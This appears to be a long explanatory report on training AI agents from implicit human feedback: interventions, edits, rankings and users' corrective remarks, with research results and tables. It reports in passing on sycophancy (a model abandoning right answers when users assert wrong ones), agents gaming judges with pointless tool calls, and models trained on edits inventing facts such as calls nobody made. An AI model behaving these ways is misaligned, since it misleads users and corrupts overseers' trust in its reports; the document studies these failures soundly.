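Often the worker gives no verdict at all. Robotics researchers had the same problem with people who supervise a machine and step in only when it goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed Expert Intervention Learning, which they tested on a driving task. The expert watches the car and can take the wheel at any moment. The method draws three conclusions:

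- While the expert does nothing, the car's situation and action are good enough.
- When the expert takes over, the car has got into a bad situation.
- What the expert does next shows how to get out of it.

"Good enough" is meant only to place the action above a threshold, without implying that the expert would have done the same. Even so, the car learned to avoid collisions with about a minute of expert control, because it also learned from the long stretches when the expert didn't intervene.

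The inference works because the expert is watching constantly, can see trouble coming and can act immediately. To see how much the watching matters, suppose one in ten of an agent's steps is wrong, and a reviewer objects to 90% of the wrong steps she looks at and none of the right ones. If she looks at every step, about 1% of the steps that pass without objection are wrong. If she looks at one in five, the figure is over 8%, hardly better than the 10% with no reviewer.

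An office agent comes close to the driving case when it pauses before sending a refund and the worker has to open the draft, can see the amount and the booking, and can reject it with one click. Even then, her silence counts as acceptance only of what was on the screen, so if she saw the reply but not the policy search, she has not accepted the search. If the agent works in the background and she reads only a daily summary, her silence is almost no evidence that she accepted its work. Silence is also poor evidence when objecting takes more effort than fixing the reply herself, or when the mistake is discovered only after the customer complains.

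*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to look for signs of approval in conversations, and the model's instructions list moving on to the next stage as positive feedback. That is reasonable if the next stage depends on the last one being right, but a user who moves on because they have given up on the agent looks much the same.

Some evidence suggests that people don't just accept whatever they are given. *Bsmooth* (2016) tested for laziness by comparing how often workers picked a given meaning for a search term when they had to choose it themselves and when it was already filled in. The rates were similar, even when the default was bad. However, checking a search term takes seconds, so the result may not apply to a forty-step run, which takes much longer to check.

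*MILE* (2025), also from robotics, models how a person decides whether to step in, instead of assuming that silence always means the same thing. An office version would need to record whether the worker opened the draft and what she was shown. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that the kind of response a person chooses is also informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. Similarly, a worker who deletes a draft and starts again probably thought it was beyond editing.

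### Ranking whole trajectories

So far the worker has ranked replies that she can read in a minute. The same formulas work for whole trajectories, with $y_w$ and $y_l$ as two complete runs, but each comparison takes far more reading. The annotators of *OSReward* (2026) had to go through every screenshot, thought and action in runs on a computer screen. The failed search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (word fragments), so comparing two would mean reading about as much text as a novel. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experts needed 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of plans and programs for testing agents, with the agents' code and logs at hand.

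People don't always read even short texts in full. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed annotators' mouse movements as they compared ordinary responses and found that they tended to skip the later parts. If annotators who aren't reading closely fall back on a habit, such as favoring concise answers, the rewards will reflect it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry model can perfectly fit choices made by such a habit and still reverse the order people would choose on reflection. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

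Choosing the better of two runs may be easier than finding out what went wrong in one. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026) read complete failed runs and named the same root step only 40.3% of the time. In over a third of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two people chose the better run in each of 291 pairs, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. However, these runs were much shorter, averaging between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, and the researchers had already discarded pairs on which automatic judges disagreed.

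What do people prefer when both runs succeed? Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, studied agents that book rides for the Chinese company Didi's kind of service, using simulated customers. They first removed failed runs, which deals with the missing zero point, and then asked annotators which of two runs was more efficient. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each run has a cost:

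$$C = 0.12 \times \text{extra tool calls} + 0.24 \times \text{extra messages to the user}$$

"Extra" means beyond what a person needed for the same task. An extra message lowers a run's score about twice as much as an extra tool call. Four extra messages, or eight extra tool calls, lower the score by about 1.0, so annotators should prefer the run without them 73% of the time.

On new tasks the formula predicted 78.7% of choices. Weighting messages and tool calls equally predicted 77.3%, a difference of one pair out of 75, so the formula's two-to-one weighting adds little. The formula predicted 90.6% of choices when the runs differed in messages. When they differed only in tool calls, it was right half the time, because the annotator preferred the run with more calls in 11 of 22 pairs.

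A second annotator agreed with 78.3% of those choices, more than the formula did, so they were not random. People seem to have been judging whether an extra call checked something useful, which a count can't measure. However, most of the labels came from one person, and preferences about service may differ outside China.

Automatic judges have a different bias, toward unnecessary tool use. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred a run that used tools even when the task needed none, so an agent trained on their verdicts could raise its reward with pointless calls. The best judge they tested chose the right run 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5 was right 85% of the time about whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, but only 46% of the time on hard planning tasks with several turns. Accuracy also fell with length, and beyond 32,000 tokens several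 judges did worse than chance. Two of the search runs from *SearchAuditor* would together be about four times that length.

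## How does a user's edit become training data?

When the support worker changes €120 to €240 and sends the reply, the software can record the customer's message and the rest of the agent's input ($x$), the agent's draft ($y$) and the text she sent ($y'$). She makes the edit to give the customer the right answer, so the company gets this record without hiring an annotator. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers can read the record: the edited text is an example to imitate, it is preferred to the draft, and the amount of editing is a cost.

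### Three readings of one edit

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the edited text, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

The loss falls as the model, $\pi$, becomes more likely to write the €240 reply by itself. The agent's draft plays no part.

Preference training pairs the draft $y$ with the user's edited text $y'$, using the edited text as the preferred output. The loss is the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\hat r(y') - \hat r(y))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward.

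The cost method ignores what the worker wrote and uses only how much she changed. An edit distance $\Delta(y, y')$ gives the cost $c$ of each draft, and developers train a cost model $f$ to predict it by minimizing $(f(x,y) - c)^2$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar f(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the frozen starting copy. The bar on $f$ marks a pessimistic estimate. Where several cost models fit the data well, the method uses the highest predicted cost, so the agent gains nothing from odd drafts whose true cost nobody has measured.

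The three readings differ most when the worker sends a draft unchanged:

| Reading | What training uses | Effect of an unchanged draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | The edited text | The draft becomes an example to copy |
| Preference | The edited text and the draft | None, because the two texts are identical |
| Cost | The draft and the amount of editing | The draft gets the best possible score |

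### When should each one work best?

Misra and colleagues compare the methods mathematically. Their ideal model, $\pi_\star$, starts from the frozen copy and shifts probability toward drafts with a low expected edit cost. By this standard, a draft that users leave unedited counts as good even if it contains mistakes.

Their main assumption about users is the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

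Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user who gets draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. Suppose the ideal model would write the €240 reply nine times as often as the €120 reply. Then users who get the €120 draft must change it to the €240 reply nine times as often as users who get the €240 draft change it to the €120 reply. Users can make some bad edits, as long as the rates of good and bad edits keep this ratio.

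If the equation holds, edits follow the Bradley-Terry model, with low cost in place of high reward. This justifies using DPO on them, even though the agent wrote only one text in each pair. Real editing may be less balanced, because deleting two paragraphs is much faster than writing them. Users might therefore shorten long replies more often than they extend short ones, even when the longer version is better, which would bias the pairs toward brevity.

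The researchers also assume that a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best possible reply. They prove that editing then reduces the distance between the agent's outputs and the ideal to at most $1 - \gamma$ times its original value. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the distance is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance after editing is at most 0.6. A model that imitates the edits perfectly might still be 0.6 from the ideal, however many edits it trains on. The company could deploy that model, collect edits of its better drafts and train again, which would lower the limit to 0.45.

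Imitation should therefore work best when edits bring the text close to ideal. Preferences should work best when users fix only part of the text, because the pair still shows which version is better, but this method needs data that covers the kinds of output the trained model will produce. The cost method should work best when the starting model already writes good drafts fairly often and the cost is easy to model, for example as a weighted sum of a few features like the ride-booking formula.

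### An experiment with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preferences, but not the cost method, which was difficult to implement. They took their tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), whose method infers preferences from edits and keeps them in the prompt.

The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote summaries and emails based on articles from four sources. Each source had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", which the agent could learn only from edits. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user, who was either "strong" and edited for every preference on the list, or "weak" and edited for a random selection of them. The researchers collected 20,000 summarization examples and 10,000 email examples from each kind of user, then tested the trained agents on 200 new tasks, always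 with the strong user.

The amount of editing was measured as the number of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the draft. A score of 0.21 means about 21 changes per 100 words.

| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
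| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The imitation results for summaries fit the theory. Training on complete edits nearly halved the cost, while training on partial edits barely changed it. DPO did better than imitation on partial edits, although imitation's results there varied a lot between runs. For emails, DPO did better with both kinds of user, so the completeness of the edits can't be the only factor.

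On summaries with the strong user, DPO made the agent worse than no training. The DPO-trained models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. This may be because DPO can make the preferred output itself less likely, as already seen with tool calls. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows, in a simplified model that ignores word order, that the lost probability shifts to sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred text from the rejected one. An imitation loss counteracts this by rewarding the preferred text directly, which may be why adding the two losses worked so well on summaries.

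The combination didn't help with emails from weak users, where its drafts needed as much editing as the untrained model's (0.49 for both). The researchers suspect that they gave the imitation loss the wrong weight. They chose the weight by how well the model predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing its own drafts will need.

A company can't know in advance which column of the table describes its users. Misra and colleagues therefore also kept all three trained models and let software choose among them during use. For each new task, the software picks the model with the lowest value of

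$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $C$ is the model's total edit cost so far, $N$ is the number of times the software has used it, and $t$ is the number of tasks. The first term is the model's average cost. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, favors models with few trials, so that one unlucky draft doesn't rule a model out.

This method was not the best in any column, because it used some of the 200 tasks to try worse models. Its largest shortfall from the best method averaged 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined losses, 0.577 for imitation and 0.870 for DPO. The ranking stayed the same when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the user in the test. Choosing a model during use is therefore a safe option, but only slightly safer than combining the losses.

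Simulated users, not people, made the edits in this experiment. Each worked from a list of preferences and didn't get tired or run out of time. The preferences concerned style and format, so the results don't show how well the methods would teach an agent to handle a refund correctly. Weak users skipped preferences at random, so each preference still appeared in some edits, whereas a busy support worker would probably skip the same tedious ones every time.

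### What do real users change?

Much of the recent evidence on real edits comes from medicine, where "ambient scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and a clinician edits it before filing. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. Changes of terminology appeared in 11.6% and changes of language style in only 7.2%, whereas the simulated users edited for style alone. The researchers didn't check whether the clinicians' changes were correct.

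Clinicians also tend to delete or add whole sentences instead of rewording existing ones. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) counted 216,199 deleted sentences, 165,939 new ones and 52,542 replacements across 62,811 sections of notes.

Sentences that a user adds are a problem for training if they contain information the agent couldn't have had. Suppose the support worker adds, "I have called the hotel and your room is cancelled." The sentence is true when she sends it, but an agent that learns to imitate it will tell customers about phone calls that nobody made. The preference method would also favor the sentence, and the cost method would penalize the draft for leaving out a call that hadn't yet happened.

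Such additions are common. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 real patient encounters and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. Those notes are private, so for their training experiment the researchers instead had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match the summaries that clinicians had written. They then trained three small models to imitate the results.

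Training on the raw edits made the models include more of what clinicians consider important, but it also made them invent things. On a scale from 1 to 5, the accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then filtered the edits:

1. GPT-5.5 splits each edit into its smallest parts, each with a single purpose.
2. It checks every part against the patient's earlier notes.
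3. The software undoes the parts that the notes don't support.
4. The model trains on the remaining text.

Filtering the edits kept much of the improvement and largely prevented invented details. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well grounded as the untrained model's. Ten patients is a small sample, and the edits were partly artificial. The filter also makes mistakes. In one check, it agreed with clinicians on 78% of changes.

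Programmers' edits need filtering as well. Microsoft's coding teams describe their method in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). Software replays a recorded editing session, rebuilds the files as they stood at one moment, and takes the next action as the right answer. To teach the model to suggest several edits at once, the software also moves recent edits from the session history into the answer. An automatic judge keeps an edit only if it has the same purpose as the rest of the answer or is a logical next step. Other filters check that the suggestion is correct, necessary and in line with the developer's intent.

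### Does a small edit mean a small mistake?

The usual edit distance is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Take a draft that tells the customer, "Refunds take 5 days." Here are two possible edits:

| Edited text | Words changed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds take 15 days | 1 replaced | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Please allow 5 days for your refund | 2 replaced, 3 added | 5/4 = 1.25 |

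The rewrite counts as an edit five times as large as the changed number, yet it gives the customer the same information. The changed number could determine whether they can pay their rent.

In longer texts, a small but important edit adds very little to the edit cost. In an 80-word refund reply, changing €120 to €240 adds about 0.01, while cutting 40 words of apology adds 0.50. An agent trained to minimize edit cost would gain 40 times as much from dropping the apology as from getting the amount right.

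Real edits include many small changes that alter meaning. In the clinical notes that Guo and colleagues studied, one clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg", and another changed "due to" to "likely due to", which turns a stated cause into a suspected one. Large edits can matter too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that discussed her reflux medication and diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Edit distance alone doesn't separate these cases from a change of tone.

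Edit distance isn't a very good measure of style or effort. *PREDICT* (2024) compares two haiku and a plain sentence that all summarize the same article about hot dogs. The haiku were written from the same prompt, but by Levenshtein distance one of them is closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) found a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 between Levenshtein distance and the time people spent editing. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of AI text. Paragraphs of higher perceived quality tended to need less editing, but the correlation was only −0.31, so perceived quality would account for about a tenth of the variation in edit distance.

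Edits also depend partly on who makes them. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 13.5% of clinicians were "high-intensity" editors, whose edits cut about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate majority's did. If one of these clinicians gets the harder cases, a cost model may fail to separate the editor's habits from the agent's mistakes. The software matters too. Copilot users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the code editor stopped showing them suggestions they had already ignored, although the model was the same.

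Counting changes in content instead of wording solves part of the problem. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares a draft reply to a patient with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence, and counts what the clinician would have to add or remove. Differences in wording don't add to the count, but a missing warning still adds as much as a missing pleasantry.

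Somebody has to judge how severe each edit is. For *RADAR* (2026), a dataset of corrections to radiology reports, an experienced radiologist labeled each edit as critical, moderate or negligible, separately from the type of edit. A support team could do the same for a sample of its edits and multiply each edit's word count by a weight for its severity. For the corrected refund to count for more than the shortened apology, its weight would have to be over 40 times as large. Ignoring word count and giving each edit a fixed score based on its severity would be simpler.

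### Mistakes that nobody edits

These measures apply only to changes users make. A worker with thirty cases waiting may correct the amount but leave a confusing explanation of the refund policy, because rewriting it would take ten minutes. Imitation then teaches the agent to write the confusing explanation, and the cost method treats it as faultless. In preference training, the explanation appears in both texts and its effect largely cancels out, so the agent gets little encouragement to repeat it but doesn't learn to improve it.

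More data won't help if users never fix the explanation. Misra and colleagues' guarantees for learning from imitation and preferences require users to have some chance of producing the best reply from any draft. When a repair is always too much work, that chance is zero and the guarantees no longer apply. The model is then systematically biased toward errors that are tedious to fix.

Timothy Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, told Dartmouth that changing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than writing from scratch. He guesses that drafts help substantially when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. These are one physician's estimates, and the team has not yet measured editing time. The estimates suggest that the worst drafts may produce no useful edits, because people delete them and start again. The software might record this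 as a very large edit, or as no edit if the worker writes the new reply in another window.

Other mistakes survive because nobody notices them. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors would enter the training data as approved text. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians already needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

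Even a carefully edited text may reflect how much time the person had more than what they think is best. The Dartmouth researchers found that AI drafts tended to be more thorough and empathetic than replies from rushed physicians, so training an agent to imitate those physicians could make it more curt. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore built two separate test sets, one of 300 replies that clinicians had sent during their normal work and one of 300 that paid clinicians wrote without the same time pressure, following a guide to what a good reply contains. A support team could do this on a smaller scale by taking a random sample of replies, including ones that nobody edited, and giving an experienced worker enough time to correct them fully.

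## What can be learned when a user says the agent is wrong?

A support worker who has no time to rewrite a confusing explanation may still tell the agent what is wrong with it. Most people seem to correct chat systems this way. In a small user study, *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually send a follow-up message containing the correction, while 35.3% edit an earlier message and 23.5% start again. (The percentages all fit a group of 17 people.)

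A remark can cover more cases than an edit. Changing €120 to €240 corrects one reply. If the worker writes "flexible bookings have their own policy", she identifies the misconception behind the reply. Her remark applies to every flexible booking the agent handles, and so does any mistake in it.

### Five kinds of remark

To use such remarks, developers first have to find them among ordinary messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, have a language model read each conversation and pick out the messages that fit one of five classes:

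| Class | Example from the refund case | What it tells the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing | "I meant the hotel refund, not the flight" | The agent misread the request |
| Pointing out an error, with the fix | "It's a flexible rate, so she gets €240" | What is wrong and what would be right |
| Pointing out an error, without the fix | "That amount is wrong" | Roughly where the problem is |
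| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the policy?" | The user has doubts |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The user seems satisfied |

New questions and neutral chat belong to none of these classes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same five names but defines "asking for clarification" as asking for information that the answer left out, so counts from different datasets may not be comparable.

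Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Two of them independently labeled about half of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact class. Later in the conversations, more than half of user messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

GPT-4o-mini was much worse than the human labelers at identifying feedback. Of the messages it labeled as feedback, 61% were correct, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Newer models are probably better at this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who used a Qwen3 model, report no accuracy figure for this stage.

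Praise needs particular care because it does not always mean the agent did well. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Others thank an agent out of politeness after it has failed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded praise because they wanted to improve faulty answers.

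### Does the remark apply to anyone else?

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is right for that user, but a model trained on it might start leaving cheese out of pasta recipes for everyone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each remark as general, if it would improve the answer for another person asking the same question, or personal. General remarks pointed out factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essential information, while personal ones expressed wishes about tone or length or gave details of the user's own situation. The model classified 47.9% of the remarks as general. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, but lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

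So about half of the complaints in these conversations were unsuitable for training a shared model. The proportion could be quite different in a workplace. "Flexible bookings have their own policy" is true for every customer of this travel company but may be false at another company, so a support team would have to ask whether a remark holds across its own company. "Sign it with my first name" is a personal preference at any company.

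### The user may be the one who is mistaken

Suppose the agent had offered €240 and a new support worker who knew only the standard policy had told it the amount should be €120. The log entry would look the same as a valid correction, including a proposed fix.

The agent's reaction won't reveal the mistake. In Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The experiment then continued each conversation in several ways:

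| The user's next message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model usually adopted the answer the user stated, whether it was right or wrong. It accepted the correct answer in 70% of the cases where its own was wrong, and it gave up 65% of its right answers when the user stated a wrong one. Adding "you are wrong" to the stated answer made little difference to how often the model adopted a correct one. An agent's change of answer after a user's remark is therefore little evidence that the remark was true.

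An objection that offers no alternative can still do some good if the model has room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens in reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and gave up 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and gave up 14%. Whether the challenge pays off depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is that share, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the rate of giving up right answers, accuracy changes by

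$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

which is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 76%. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. A model that was right 90% of the time would lose about eight points at the same rates. The rates do change with the task, however. On an easier test, the same model gave up only 3.6% of its right answers, and the break-even point rose to 93%.

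Tran found that a bare objection did far more harm than good, while Lee mostly found the reverse, probably because the tasks differ. Trivia answers are hard to work out by thinking longer, Tran asked for short answers, and a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer among its options. Both used small models, and larger ones may be less likely to abandon a right answer after an objection.

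A flag is therefore a claim, and someone has to check it, most obviously against the source, before it becomes training data. For the refund, software could fetch the policy for the booking's rate and attach it to the worker's remark. If the policy supports her, the remark can be used for training. If it doesn't, someone who knows the policies should decide.

The fetched text has to contain the relevant fact. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence for each trivia question they had got wrong twice. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of these errors, while sentences that were on topic but lacked the answer corrected at most 12% and could also make models abandon correct answers. A general page about refunds would be little help in checking what the worker said about flexible rates.

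### Two ways to train on a remark

The simpler way to use the user's remark is to rewrite the agent's answer. A language model receives the request, the original answer and the remark, and writes a better answer. The agent then trains on the new answer by supervised fine-tuning, without seeing the remark.

The other way uses no rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a model often does better once it has seen the user's complaint. They train the unaided model toward what it would have said with the complaint in view:

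1. The model receives the request $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. The user replies with a message $o$.
3. Software puts $o$ into the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer.
4. The same model goes through its old answer again and calculates how likely each token would have been with $o$ in the prompt.
5. Training makes tokens more likely if the remark raised their probability, and less likely if the remark lowered it.

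The score for token number $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the refund model gave "€120" a probability of 0.60 when it wrote the draft, and would have given it 0.03 with the worker's remark in view. The score is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. The word "refund" might be equally likely either way and score zero, so training leaves it alone.

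In the researchers' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, and the method penalizes them.

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. The filter had kept only about 3% of the original collection. After training on them, Qwen3-8B did better on all five measures:

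| Test | Before | After, filtered conversations | After, random conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and they shrink or disappear on unfiltered conversations, but they didn't require anyone to label the data or write better answers. Imitating the logged answers instead cut a smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older models had written those answers and users had often been unhappy with them.

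The method also adapts quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model adapted to those too. The judge was instructed to assess style and ignore factual accuracy, so this result only covers personal preferences.

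Messages that have nothing to do with the answer produce almost no training signal. If the user's next message is "What is 27*4?", the probabilities of the words in an earlier email barely change. A mistaken correction, however, can teach the model the user's error, because the method relies on the model's readiness to follow the user, and Tran's results suggest that models follow wrong statements about as readily as right ones. If the new support worker wrongly insists on €120, training would make "€240" less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

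### Which step was the remark about?

People usually comment on an agent's work at the end, when the mistake may be many steps back. In the six-step refund run, the worker objects to the draft, but her objection should apply to step 3, where the mistake was made.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its own model with hints placed at the faulty step. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, that one mistake hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a short hint just before the bad call, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by the list. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. The hinted model then acts as a teacher for that turn only,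 and training moves the unhinted model toward it. Cursor also uses ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole attempt.

Cursor's method works the same way as that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the hints are constructed during training instead of coming from users. Cursor applied it to habits ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, which shows that the technique is practical for a commercial agent. The result is weaker evidence about learning from users' remarks, which can be vague, personal or wrong in ways that a list of available tools is not. Cursor also gives no figures for how much the hints contributed.

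Two research systems suggest that it matters both where feedback is applied and what it contains. *HINT-SD* (2026) found that correcting only the turns responsible for a failure worked better than applying feedback to the whole run or to every turn. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), the teacher sees a written diagnosis of the turn, the tool's response and the final outcome. Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis. A teacher that saw only the diagnosis scored 1.0 point lower than one that saw all three, while one that saw only the tool's response scored 4.5 points lower. Software, not users, wrote the feedback in both systems, and *HINT-SD* notes that its training signal depends on that feedback being correct.

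A real user's message must first be turned into such a hint. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while people use the agent. After each reply from the user, a judging model votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). It also checks whether the message contains a real correction. "Thanks, looks good" gets only a score, while "You should have checked the file first" also becomes a short hint, which then works as in the methods above.

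The tests used simulated users, including a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The measure was the number of sessions before the agent's opening reply suited the user three times in a row. Scores and hints together took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Hints are informative but rare, which is probably why they did so poorly alone. Hint quality also mattered. The system normally writes several candidate hints and keeps the one that changes the model's likely wording least. In a test with a larger model, picking a hint at random increased the sessions needed by the combined method from 12.5 to 16.1, no better than scores alone (15.8).

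### Does the remark add anything?

A modern model asked to improve an old answer will often find the mistake by itself. A user's remark is worth collecting only if training with it works better than training without it, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which a detector had found a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers. In one version it saw the old answer and the complaint. In the other it saw only the original request. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, and added a comparison group of random conversations. These are the results for conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models:

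| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, written from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

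Using the complaints in training helped on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short two-turn questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, training on answers that used the complaint gave the worst results of the three kinds of training. Mistral still improved greatly on WildBench, but only because it was copying a much stronger model. Liu and colleagues call the signal noisy and suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear requests.

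The comparison has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer when it used the complaint but not when it wrote from scratch, so the rewrites based on complaints may have kept some of the old answer's faults. Second, the complaint detector was poor. When it had to separate complaints from praise and neutral messages, only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints were complaints, so many of the supposedly informed rewrites may have responded to a complaint that nobody made.

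Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation was at fault. They had models revise the same old answer twice, once with the user's remark and once without, which better isolates the remark's effect. A judging model then checked whether each revision dealt with the remark. On 1,000 real conversations, including the remark raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

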